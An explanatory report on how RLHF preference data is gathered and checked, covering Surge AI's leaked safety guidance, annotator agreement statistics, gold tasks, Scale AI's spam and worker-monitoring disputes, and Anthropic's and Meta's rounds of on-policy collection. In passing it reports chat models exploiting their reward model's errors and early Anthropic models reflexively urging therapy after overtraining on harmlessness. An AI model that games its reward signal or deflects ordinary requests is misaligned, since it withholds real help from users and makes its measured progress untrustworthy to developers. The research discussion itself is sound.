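In July 2025, Surge AI left an 83-page document called "Updated Safety Guidance" open to anyone with the link. According to Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025), Surge told annotators that most of the changes allowed chatbots to do more than before. It also told them that if they marked an answer as unsafe but personally thought it was fine, they might be misreading the rules or overthinking. Surge was using annotators' own opinions to check whether they had understood its rules, a fairly sensible way to combine extension with personal judgement.

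The document taught many of its distinctions with similar prompts that called for different responses:

- A chatbot should refuse to explain "how do I break into an office building?" but could describe in general terms how people do it.
- It couldn't give instructions for making a 3D gun but could explain how manufacturers make guns.
- It should refuse to write an essay claiming that all gay people push an agenda, but could tell a joke about gay people that wasn't insulting.

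A burglar could easily reword the question about the office building, so the wording offers little protection. Limiting the answer to general information probably provides most of the protection. Thomas le Bonniec, a doctoral researcher who studies digital labor, told Inc. that annotators have a murky task because they must judge whether a user is curious or dangerous.

Some rules were simpler. Claims that AI would take over the world counted as "Unrelated to Safety". The chatbot was never to give medical advice and should instead tell the user to consult a professional. If an annotator counted the question about a child's medicine as medical advice, both the teaspoon answer and the measuring-spoon answer would break the rules.

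Surge took the document down after Inc. asked about it. A spokesperson said it was several years old and "purely for our internal research", and that the examples were deliberately provocative so that models could learn what danger looks like. Surge had last updated it on July 16, 2024, a year earlier, so only the original version could be several years old. It is also unclear whose rules these were. Inc. names Google and OpenAI among Surge's clients, and Futurism mentions Anthropic's Claude as a model Surge's contractors work on, but neither links the document to a particular customer.

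The same month, Business Insider obtained a spreadsheet of websites for Surge contractors to use or avoid while working on Claude. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* counts more than 120 approved sites, including Harvard, Bloomberg and the Mayo Clinic, and more than 50 banned ones, including The New York Times, Reddit and Stanford University. Tom's Guide suggests licensing or copyright was the likely reason for the bans, but this can't fully explain the list, because many approved sites also restrict use of their content. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell and Morningstar said they had no agreement allowing Anthropic to train on their data.

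Anthropic said that Surge had created the spreadsheet without its involvement, and that it hadn't known about the document and couldn't validate its contents. Surge declined to comment on who had created it but said it was looking into the matter, according to the Business Insider excerpt in beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*. If Anthropic's account is right, a vendor was making decisions about Claude's training data without Anthropic's knowledge. A lab's own records may therefore be missing some of the instructions that shaped its model.

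### What a rival could have learned

The rules about what a chatbot may say were probably among the least valuable parts of these documents. A rival could learn much the same by typing both versions of the office-building question into the finished chatbot. Surge's method of teaching the rules would have been more useful, because pairs of similar prompts show a boundary more clearly than a definition does. Its warning about overthinking also suggests that annotators had been marking too many harmless answers as unsafe. Without that warning, a new team might have discovered the problem only after paying for the labels.

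Scale's manuals for Google were more sensitive because they showed where Bard was weak and what Google was trying to fix. Its files on Meta and xAI gave similar hints about those companies' plans. This information would have lost value as the models improved, and a large competitor could probably have found many of Bard's weaknesses by testing it. These reports contain no evidence that a competitor used any of the documents.

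The leaks could have saved a developer with no guidelines of its own some weeks of drafting. But InstructGPT's instructions had been public since 2022 and already contained definitions, an order of priorities and a rule for ties. Neither these nor the reported leaks showed which instructions annotators had misunderstood or which changes had improved the model. Any labeling protocols that thieves took from Mercor in 2026 would have the same gap, unless the files also included results. A new team would still have had to give its draft to annotators, read their first few hundred judgements and rewrite any instructions they had misunderstood.

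## Designing the comparison and checking the labels

The form annotators fill in limits what they can report. An annotator who finds one answer far better may click the same button as one who can hardly tell the two apart. A developer has to decide how many answers to show at once and whether to record how strong a preference is, and then check whether annotators read the answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their forms in fair detail but wrote much less about their checks, so most of the evidence on checking comes from a vendor and from journalists.

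### Rankings and pairs

OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, enough for six to 36 pairs. The 33,207 prompts for InstructGPT's reward model therefore yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, or fewer if the contractors marked many ties.

These pairs are not independent, because an annotator who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C without making another judgement. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, about as many as the possible outcomes of 18 or 19 two-way choices. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine therefore carry at most about half as much information as 36 independent comparisons. A single mistake can also affect several pairs. If an annotator misreads the best of nine answers and ranks it last, all eight pairs that include it will be wrong.

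To save computation, Ouyang and colleagues kept all the pairs from one prompt together in training, so the reward model scores each of nine answers once instead of scoring two answers for each of 36 pairs. They also averaged the loss over each prompt's pairs, so a ranking of nine answers counts for no more than a ranking of four. The effective size of the dataset is between its number of prompts and its number of pairs.

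Anthropic collected a choice between two replies at each turn of a conversation, so each later comparison includes the earlier turns. Lambert writes that developers can use every turn as a separate training prompt but have to do it carefully to avoid biasing the data. For example, if a worker has long conversations about a favorite topic, that topic could otherwise be counted many times.

Anthropic's workers marked their choice on an eight-point scale. An even number of points leaves no midpoint for a tie, so workers had to lean one way. Anthropic reduced each rating to a binary choice before training its reward model.

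Meta also showed annotators two answers. They came from two variants of the model, with different settings for temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. This made the answers less alike. Annotators chose one and then said whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure").

Comparing two answers is easier than ranking many. Meta's answers averaged 234 tokens, so ranking nine of them would have meant reading about 1,600 words and keeping all nine in mind. Ranking probably made more sense when models wrote shorter answers, such as those in Anthropic's public helpfulness data, which averaged 88 tokens.

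For safety comparisons, Meta's annotators also recorded whether each answer was safe. In 18% of the safety data the chosen answer was safe and the other wasn't, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Recording only which answer was preferred would have lost this information. The basic loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so a comparison of two unsafe answers teaches the reward model that one is better but not that both are unsafe.

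Annotators can instead rate each answer separately, perhaps from 1 to 5, and developers can then pair a high-rated answer with a lower-rated one. Ratings can show that both answers are bad, but one person's 4 may be another's 3, a problem that direct comparison avoids. Lambert says developers commonly train on relative judgements and keep ratings as extra information. He calls interface design more of an art than a science because few people have studied how small changes affect annotators. Meta chose pairs based on its reasoning about prompt variety, not a test, and Touvron and colleagues left other formats to future work.

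### Using the strength of a preference

Meta put the four strengths to use by adding a margin, m, to the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m )

The margin is larger for stronger preferences. Suppose it is 1 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better", and the reward model scores the chosen answer 0.8 above the other. If the annotator picked "negligibly better", the loss is 0.37, the same as without a margin. If the annotator picked "significantly better", the loss is 0.80, and it doesn't fall to 0.37 until the gap reaches 1.8. Training therefore pushes the two scores further apart when the annotator's preference is stronger.

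The margin also makes careless clicks more harmful. If an annotator mistakenly marks the lower-scoring answer as significantly better, the margin increases the correction to the scores from 0.69 to 0.86. A developer that uses margins has to trust its annotators to judge how much better an answer is, as well as which one is better.

Touvron and colleagues found that the margin made the helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs that were easy to separate. They tested the final models on 1,000 comparisons held back from each batch. The table shows how often each model scored the annotator's choice higher.

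| Annotator's view of the chosen answer | Helpfulness model, helpfulness comparisons | Safety model, safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

On the closest pairs, both models did little better than chance. Annotators also agreed with each other less on these pairs, and nobody can predict a nearly arbitrary choice, so the models may not be at fault. The overall figures of 63.2% and 64.5% are below the simple averages of the four rows (66% and 73%), which suggests that weak preferences were common. They became more common as Meta's model improved. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the chat model, so a single average can make a useful reward model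 look poor.

A team that didn't record how strongly annotators preferred one answer over the other can estimate it afterwards. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons, shuffling the data differently for each. For each pair of answers, they averaged the ten models' score gaps. In one pair, the user wanted help with a running routine. One answer asked what kind of running the user was interested in, and the other asked what kind of program. The average gap was 0.003, which is almost no difference.

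For about a quarter of the pairs, the average gap was negative, meaning the models tended to prefer the answer the worker had rejected, even though they had trained on the worker's label. Wang and colleagues then trained new reward models on separate slices of the data. Those trained on the fifth with the lowest gaps did worse than guessing, and flipping the labels in that fifth made them much better.

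The researchers checked the labels against GPT-4, which agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the strongest estimated preference, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 lowest. This looks like good evidence that the labels on the lowest pairs were wrong. However, the researchers also used GPT-4 to clean the comparisons on which they tested their reward models, so a better test result partly reflects closer agreement with GPT-4. Some of the flipped labels may have come from careful workers with unusual opinions.

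### What an agreement rate shows

InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every pair has one right answer, the annotators are equally skilled and their mistakes are independent, this is enough to work out how often each of them is right. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if p is the chance that one of them is right,

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

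which gives p = 0.84. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are, with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or 93%.

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If annotators choose the first and second answers equally often, they would agree half the time by guessing, so an agreement rate of 73% gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46. This is less than halfway from guessing to perfect agreement, though each annotator may be right five times in six.

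| Agreement | Who agreed | Each person right | Majority of three right | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | Anthropic's workers with its researchers | 75% | 85% | 0.26 |
| 73% | InstructGPT's training annotators | 84% | 93% | 0.46 |
| 77% | InstructGPT's unscreened annotators | 87% | 95% | 0.54 |

The first row's estimate depends on Anthropic's workers and researchers being equally accurate. If the researchers were always right, the workers would be right only 63% of the time. The 75% figure fits Wang and colleagues' finding that about a quarter of Anthropic's labels looked wrong, but both figures rest on assumptions that could easily be false.

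With a fixed number of judgements, labelling each pair several times reduces the share of wrong labels but covers fewer pairs. If annotators are right 84% of the time, a developer with 90,000 judgements can label 90,000 pairs once and get 14,400 wrong, or label 30,000 pairs three times each, take the majority label, and get about 2,100 wrong.

This calculation may also be badly wrong, because 73% agreement has another possible explanation. Suppose that on 46% of pairs one answer is so clearly better that everyone chooses it, and on the other 54% people choose at random because neither answer is better. They agree on all of the clear pairs and half of the others, which again gives 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.46. But in this case nobody has made a mistake, and paying for a second and third opinion gains nothing.

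Having three people judge each pair doesn't distinguish between these explanations either, because all three would agree on 59.5% of pairs in both cases. Five people would all agree on 42% of pairs if the problem is mistakes and on 49% if it is pairs with no better answer, and a few hundred pairs would be enough to detect that difference. Both causes probably contribute, since Meta's figures vary so much with the strength of the preference. A team that finds mostly mistakes should train its annotators better, while one that finds mostly pairs with no better answer should show them pairs that differ more.

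### Annotators who disagree with themselves

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues question whether annotators have a preference to report, which both explanations assume. They searched two public datasets for people who had judged the same thing twice. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100.

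One PRISM annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which a user said "Hello" and the model offered to help. A PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. Across three pairs of PluriHarms prompts with the same meaning, 29% of people's repeated ratings differed by more than 15 points.

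Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had scored identical content at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real opinion but had to enter a number. These scores contain no information about what the person values. In another 14 cases, people had formed an opinion on the spot, which still contains some of that information. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

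Adding more annotators doesn't average out inconsistency if the inconsistent annotators' ratings lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half, so removing the inconsistent ones flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, carelessness doesn't fully explain the pattern, because it persisted among people who passed attention checks. Demographic and psychological traits didn't predict who would be inconsistent, so a developer couldn't easily screen for it when hiring.

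Random rating may be a simpler explanation for the lean. Someone who rates at random averages about 50 whatever the prompt, so if consistent annotators rate most prompts above 50, random raters will look lenient even though they have no lenient views. Removing them would be sensible, but the 18.6% would then reflect how harmful the prompts in this dataset were, and another dataset could give a very different figure.

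The results also apply only partly to comparisons. A person's rating can drift by 20 points on an open scale while their preference between two answers stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences between answers of clearly different quality. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators makes a better reward model.

The cheapest suggestion is to repeat a small share of tasks. Showing each annotator one pair in 50 again, with the order of the two answers swapped, adds 2% to the bill. If an annotator often prefers a different answer the second time, either they aren't reading or neither answer in those pairs is better. Comparing their choices with those of colleagues who saw the same pairs would help to tell which.

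### Gold tasks and reviewers

Teams usually test working annotators by mixing in gold tasks, which look like ordinary work but have an answer the team trusts. Suppose a good annotator matches 84% of gold answers and someone clicking at random matches 50%. After 20 gold tasks, a pass mark of 14 would catch 94% of the random clickers and wrongly fail 3% of the good annotators. If one task in 20 is a gold task, a random clicker will have done 400 tasks by the 20th gold task. A team can catch poor annotators sooner by giving newcomers more gold tasks, or by adding them when someone's results start to get worse.

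Gold tasks need answers that nearly everyone would accept, or annotators will fail them for having their own opinion. This requirement means the tasks mostly test attention, so an annotator can pass them all and still judge close pairs badly.

*How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (Scale AI, 2019) describes the use of gold tasks on Scale's GPT-2 project for OpenAI, where a 30-minute deadline left no time for annotators to check each other's work. OpenAI wanted annotators to read a snippet of text and choose the continuation that best fit an instruction, such as finding the most positive one. At about 5,000 labels an hour, getting two extra opinions on every label would have required 10,000 more judgements an hour, compared with about 250 if one task in 20 was a gold task.

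Scale AI's trusted annotators prepared gold tasks, which an automated system then served. The system could send more when it detected a drop in quality, and it gave extra weight to examples meant to counter bias. Scale also ran made-up projects to test changes safely, and audited the results. Scale says these measures let it remove careless and malicious workers while meeting OpenAI's deadlines.

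This is a vendor describing its own success, and the summary gives speeds but no error rate. The title's figure of a million labels a week is also too high, since 5,000 an hour around the clock comes to 840,000. The customer offers some support in a testimonial on Scale AI's *Annotation and Collection for Content & Language* page. Geoffrey Irving, then at OpenAI, said the tasks had "significant ambiguity in correct answers" and that Scale had adjusted its quality checks to suit. But Scale chose the testimonial, and Irving doesn't say in it how well the adjusted checks worked.

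Vendors also employ reviewers, who read finished work and approve it, correct it or send it back. This works well for written answers, because a reviewer can spot a false statement or a missing step, but less well for comparisons. If two competent people agree 73% of the time, a reviewer who judges each pair again will dispute more than a quarter of a competent annotator's work. Asking annotators to explain their choices gives the reviewer something to check, but takes longer and costs more.

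Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* describes an automated system called Archie that checks whether work follows instructions and is truthful and consistent, then reports the most common kinds of error. Scale requires Archie to match expert human reviewers before using it. That is a reasonable standard for saving labor, but a system that matches the reviewers may also miss the errors they miss.

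### Spam on Scale's Google projects

Scale's checks reportedly failed on a much larger project a few years later. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* retells an investigation by Inc., which obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a program in which Scale recruited people who were supposed to be experts in their fields to help train Google's AI. According to the documents, contributors flooded the program with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and explanations written by GPT.

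Former contractors told Inc. that checks on who was joining were minimal. A former manager at Remotasks, the Scale subsidiary where some of them worked, said that clients asked for people with particular degrees but nobody verified the degrees. The manager also said that Scale once assigned 800 spammers to a single team and didn't have enough people to track them down. Many were paid for nonsense, and some of those who were caught came back using a VPN, which hides a person's location.

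Scale's countermeasures were crude. Memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. This would have shut out honest workers there, and spammers could have used a VPN to get around it. A gold task would have caught people typing gibberish, but catching them limits the damage only if they can't come back after their accounts are removed.

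Supervisors were also told to check entries with ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect text written by ChatGPT. Such tools are hard to use fairly, even when they are quite accurate. Suppose one entry in ten is AI-written, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the entries people wrote themselves. A third of the entries it flags will be honest work. A detector also can't check a comparison in which the worker only clicks on the better answer, because the worker hasn't written anything. The worker could paste both answers into a chatbot and click on whichever one it picks.

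A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Both accounts could be largely true. The documents are good evidence that a lot of spam came in and that managers struggled with it, but they don't show how much reached Google, and Scale didn't say how much it removed. Even if its filters caught everything, Scale had paid for work it couldn't sell, and its reviewers had spent time on spam instead of on difficult judgements.

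### Monitoring the annotators

By 2026, Scale was checking its workers much more closely, at least on Outlier, its platform for language work. On October 27, the Vienna privacy group noyb announced five complaints against Scale in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). It filed them under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, with two going to the regulator in Austria and one each to those in France, Italy and the Netherlands.

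*Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports noyb's allegations that Outlier tracked workers with advertising and analytics tools, made them repeat biometric identity checks by a company called Persona, and didn't answer their requests for their own data. The French complaint also alleges that one tracking tool logged a worker's cursor movements and typing, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026).

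Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said it discloses its practices and requires workers' consent. It said it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people correctly. As of early November 2026, no regulator had ruled on the complaints.

Outlier has a separate tool that records workers' screens on some projects. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an August 2026 notice that says the tool can take an image about once a minute. Automatic detections can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image. Workers may refuse monitoring, but then can't do paid work on the projects that require it. Scale's public reply stressed consent, but the notice says the company's legal basis for screen monitoring is "legitimate interests", not consent. A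 regulator would have to weigh those interests against the workers' rights.

Some of this monitoring is clearly useful. Identity checks make it harder for a banned spammer to return under another name, and a screenshot can reveal that someone is copying from a chatbot. Trackers from advertising networks have no obvious use in checking labels, so the fraud described in Inc.'s documents does little to justify them. Monitoring can reduce cheating, but a screenshot can't show whether an annotator thought about the two answers, so a developer still has to measure judgement in other ways.

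### Biases that pass the checks

An honest, attentive annotator may still prefer an answer because it is longer or has tidy headings. Lambert lists several such biases. Verbosity and formatting are the best known, and developers can detect and correct them fairly easily in training. With prefix bias, the opening of an answer influences the choice too much. Sycophancy is harder to deal with because developers' criteria for annotators often don't mention it.

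Ordinary checks miss these biases because they compare annotators with other people, who tend to share them. Suppose that on one pair in five the longer answer is worse but looks more thorough, and every annotator chooses it. On the other pairs they are right 84% of the time, as before. Agreement rises from 73% to 78%, while the share of correct labels falls from 84% to 67%. Gold tasks won't reveal the problem if the trusted annotators who wrote them also chose the longer answers, and reviewers with the same taste won't catch it either.

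Counting how often the longer answer wins is an easy first step, but it can't show whether raters favor length itself, since longer answers often win because they contain more useful information. A better test holds the content fixed. A team can take a good answer, pad it with repetition and use the pair as a gold task in which the short version should win. It can also put the same sentences in paragraphs and in bullet points, or swap the opening lines of two answers, and see whether the choices change. Scale's examples for countering bias may have been similar, though its summary doesn't explain them. But a team can only write such tests for biases it already suspects.

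Training on only the clearest labels doesn't solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the tenth of Anthropic's data with the strongest estimated preferences, where GPT-4 and the original workers almost always agreed. Its loss on the training data quickly fell to nearly zero, but it did worse on new comparisons than models trained on some of the less clear-cut data. They concluded that it had learned surface patterns. Training it on soft labels, which treat each choice as probable instead of certain, improved it a good deal.

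## Collecting in rounds against the current model

Even accurate labels become less useful over time, because they describe answers that the model stops giving as it improves. Anthropic and Meta therefore collected comparisons in rounds, with newer models supplying the answers. Each round requires annotators, training code and a working model to be ready at the same time, and a published algorithm is little help in coordinating them.

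### How a reward model goes out of date

Suppose a team collects comparisons between answers from its first model, A, and trains a reward model on them. The reward model learns to tell A's better answers from its worse ones. Reinforcement learning then produces a new model, B, whose ordinary answers resemble A's best. The reward model was trained on few answers like these, so its scores for them are less reliable.

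If B's ordinary answers are as good as the top 1% of A's, two random answers from A have a one in 10,000 chance of both being that good. A dataset of 44,000 comparisons would include about four such pairs, but the reward model now has to compare answers of that quality all the time.

The reward model's errors also don't cancel out, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely whether they are good or merely overrated. If the reward model scores cautious-sounding answers slightly too high, B will become more and more cautious. The penalty for moving away from the supervised model slows this down, but it also limits how much B can improve.

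Some of Anthropic's early models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues found that harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in their comparisons, while helpfulness scores were still well within it. They concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. The lack of good replies in their red-teaming data made the problem worse.

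They also measured the drift more directly by splitting their comparisons in half, training a reward model on each half, and training a chat model to score well on only the first. The two reward models gave similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the chat model was exploiting mistakes specific to the first. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. The test probably understates the problem, since both reward models were trained on the same kind of data and could share mistakes.

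*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) traces such errors to having very little feedback compared with the number of possible answers. More comparisons of A's answers would help somewhat, but most would still be about answers that B no longer gives.

### Anthropic's weekly updates

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected comparisons in rounds, with annotators comparing answers from their best chat model so far. In each round, they added the new comparisons to the old ones before training the next reward model, then trained a new chat model instead of continuing to train the last one. They worried that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, so they gave annotators several versions of the model at once, which also showed which version people preferred.

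They collected the data in three tranches. The last column below shows how often their final reward model agreed with annotators' choices on helpfulness comparisons it hadn't trained on.

| Tranche | Where the answers came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Best of several | The initial model, with a reward model choosing among, usually, 16 answers | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
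| Online | Models trained with reinforcement learning, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | None | 67% |

The second tranche was an intermediate step that showed annotators the best of 16 answers. This gives them better answers to judge without retraining the chat model, though the model has to write 16 answers for each one shown.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online models to models trained on only the first two tranches. Bai and colleagues warned that this wasn't a fair comparison, because the online models had about 20% more data and better training settings, and their reward model could process twice as much of a conversation. The crowdworkers had also changed. The researchers thought the quality of their work had probably improved, although experienced workers may have drifted towards more esoteric conversations.

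They therefore ran a controlled experiment, training two chat models with the same settings. They trained one on the base tranche of about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and the other on about 15,000 comparisons from each tranche, for the same total. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

This is the best early evidence that each comparison is more useful when the answers come from a better model. It is weaker evidence for weekly updates, since only a third of the mixture came from the online models and another third came from choosing the best of several answers. The experiment also couldn't control for changes in the crowdworkers, because they had labeled the tranches at different times. A team that couldn't retrain its chat model every week might have got much of the benefit just by choosing the best of several answers, but Anthropic didn't report a test of this.

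### Llama 2's 14 batches

Meta ran a longer and much larger version of the cycle. It collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. The first four batches contained 6% of the total, and the last three contained 45%. Touvron and colleagues attribute the growth to Meta adding annotators, who also got faster with practice. Annotators began with fairly simple prompts and moved on to harder ones as the model improved.

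Meta trained five successive versions with RLHF, V1 to V5, or about one for every three batches, so weekly deliveries don't require a new model every week. Collecting comparisons from the latest version before training the next was important because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it was trained on.

In each new round, annotators compared answers from the latest model version and the previous one, so their ordinary work also tested whether the latest version was better. This test required no extra annotation and used fresh prompts.

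The rounds also made V3 worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. Until V4, Meta had its largest model write several answers to each prompt, then trained each new version to imitate the answer its reward model scored highest. At first it took these answers only from the version immediately before, so V3 learned only from V2's answers.

Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. Touvron and colleagues report a considerable improvement but give no figures, and leave the cause of the forgetting to future research. Perhaps few of V2's winning answers contained good rhymes, so V3 had few to learn from. Meta's researchers found the problem by examining the model's answers. An average reward score could easily have hidden it.

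A developer can't rely on its own reward model to measure progress, even one it updates regularly. Meta's reward models scored Llama 2 above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama 2's lead was smaller, but its latest version still had a win rate above 60%. Human raters, using a different set of prompts, preferred Llama 2 in 36% of cases and rated 31.5% as ties, so the two models were about level.

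The different prompts may explain some of this. Touvron and colleagues at Meta also checked their reward models against a more general one trained on public data and saw no sign that they had diverged from it. They thought the regular updates might have prevented this, but they didn't compare collecting in rounds with collecting all the data at once.

### Why later labels are harder to get right

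As Llama 2 improved, annotators marked far more pairs as "negligibly better" or "unsure" and fewer as "significantly better". A better model produces fewer pairs in which one answer is plainly worse. Anthropic's accuracy figures, which fell from 74% to 67%, fit this pattern.

Each label is then weaker evidence of which answer people prefer. If 80% of annotators would choose the same answer, a majority of five will match that preference 94% of the time, but if only 60% would choose it, the same reliability takes about 59 annotators. The work also takes longer. The average answer in Meta's data grew from 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last, so annotators had over 60% more to read.

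Going back to easy pairs wouldn't solve this, because if the reward model already gives the right answer a 95% chance of winning, another correct label changes its scores very little. A label on a close pair is less reliable, but it concerns a distinction the reward model hasn't learned yet. Meta's reward models were still getting more accurate with more data when collection ended, so the later batches were evidently still of some use.

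Some newer evidence suggests that close pairs are less of a problem when their labels are right. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chat model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They kept the better answer in each pair and replaced the worse one with one closer to it in quality. This lowered the trained model's win rate, as judged by another language model, by only 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points. Improving the better answers while keeping the gap about the same raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

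A reward model labeled the better answers in that experiment, so the labels on close pairs were at least consistent. Paid annotators make many more mistakes on close pairs than on easy ones. A developer can make the answers easier to compare by giving the model harder prompts, as Meta did, because two answers to a difficult request are more likely to differ noticeably.

### Meta's test of other people's data

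If comparisons of one model's answers transferred well to another's, a developer could avoid most of this work by using public data. Meta tested several reward models on its own comparisons and on public ones. Two of the reward models were public: SteamSHP-XL and one from Open Assistant, a volunteer project to build an open chat model. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the annotators. Guessing would score 50%.

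| Reward model | Meta's helpfulness comparisons | Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's helpfulness model | 63.2% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4, asked to choose | 58.6% | Not reported |
| Open Assistant's model | 53.8% | 67.7% |
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8% | 66.8% |

Open Assistant's model beat guessing by almost 18 percentage points on Anthropic's data but by less than four on Meta's, so little of its ability to judge answers carried over to Llama 2's answers. A developer who had used it to train Llama 2 would have been relying on scores barely better than chance on Meta's pairs.

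This suggests that other people's data was a poor substitute but doesn't prove it, because the reward models differed in other ways. Meta's was trained on data from the same annotators and guidelines as the test, so it may have learned Meta's idea of helpfulness as well as the typical features of Llama 2's responses. It was also built on a Llama 2 chat model, while Open Assistant's was built on a much smaller language model. GPT-4 had no special training for the task and still did better than both public reward models, so general ability must have mattered.

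Meta's pairs were also harder. Many were near-ties, and Meta's own model did worse on them than on Anthropic's pairs. The public models may also have been trained on some of the public comparisons, which would exaggerate their drop on Meta's pairs.

A fair test would train two identical reward models on equal numbers of comparisons from the same annotators, one using Llama 2's answers and the other using answers from different models. Touvron and colleagues report no such test. They did find that adding public comparisons to Meta's own caused no harm, so they kept the public data, partly because they hoped its variety would make the reward model harder to exploit.

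### A six-week calendar

A smaller developer has to fit the cycle within its vendor contract. Lambert writes that the training infrastructure, the evaluation tools and a plan for using the data must be in place before collection starts. If the team can't feed the data straight into its training pipeline, the comparisons become outdated.

The example calendar below is for a $500,000 contract that buys 100,000 comparisons at $5 each. It assumes that each batch arrives at the end of the week and that the team needs one more week to train and test a new model. Model A is the supervised model, and B and C are its successors.

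| Week | Comparisons | Model answering | What the team must have ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | A | A running reliably for annotators; final instructions; code that can read the vendor's files; A's test scores |
| 2 | 10,000 | A | People to read the first judgements; corrected instructions |
| 3 | 15,000 | A | Training for B, using the usable comparisons from weeks 1 and 2 and some public data |
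| 4 | 20,000 | B | B tested against A and running; a list of B's weaknesses for the vendor |
| 5 | 25,000 | B | Training for C, including the first comparisons of B's answers |
| 6 | 25,000 | C | C tested and running; some comparisons set aside to test the final reward model |

Even if everything goes well, the team updates its model only twice. If a bug delays B by a week, the annotators are already booked, so in week 4 they compare 20,000 pairs of A's answers. The first comparisons of B's answers then arrive at the end of week 5 instead of week 4. C can't be ready until the contract is over, so the last 25,000 comparisons are also of B's answers. The one-week delay leaves 45% of the data, worth $225,000, one version behind.

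Those comparisons still have some value. Anthropic and Meta both kept their older data, and judgements of A's answers help the reward model recognise bad answers. But the team has paid full price for more of the same kind of data it already had, and it has no comparisons from the model it meant to improve next.

A week is short but realistic for training. Meta's reinforcement learning runs took 200 to 400 steps. Each step took about five and a half minutes for the largest model, so its runs lasted about 18 to 37 hours. That leaves some time to train the reward model and test the result, but very little to find out why a run failed.

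B might also arrive on time but be worse than A. A team can limit the damage by keeping A running and taking one answer from each model, much as Meta did. Annotators' choices will then quickly show that B is worse, and the reward model can learn from B's mistakes. Hugging Face's team had to keep collecting from models it didn't trust. To use this method, it would have needed an older model worth going back to.

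### How much on-policy data matters now

Lambert calls the need for on-policy data "not well documented". He points to the repeated rounds of data collection behind early versions of Claude and Llama 2, and to *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote. The study used 17 reward models to train the same chat model, an 8-billion-parameter supervised version of the open model Tülu 3. Before this training, the chat model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

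Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the RewardBench 2 benchmark produced chat models of similar quality, about level with a version of Tülu 3 trained by DPO, which averaged 60.3. But results dropped sharply if the reward model came from a different line of models from the chat model, or if it was trained on prompts unlike those used in the reinforcement learning. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely helped.

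This means a developer without its own data can't assume that the top-ranked reward model will work once downloaded. Malik and colleagues recommend copying its recipe instead. Lambert made the same point in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, where he described on-policy reward models as ones that "mirror the model they're trying to train".

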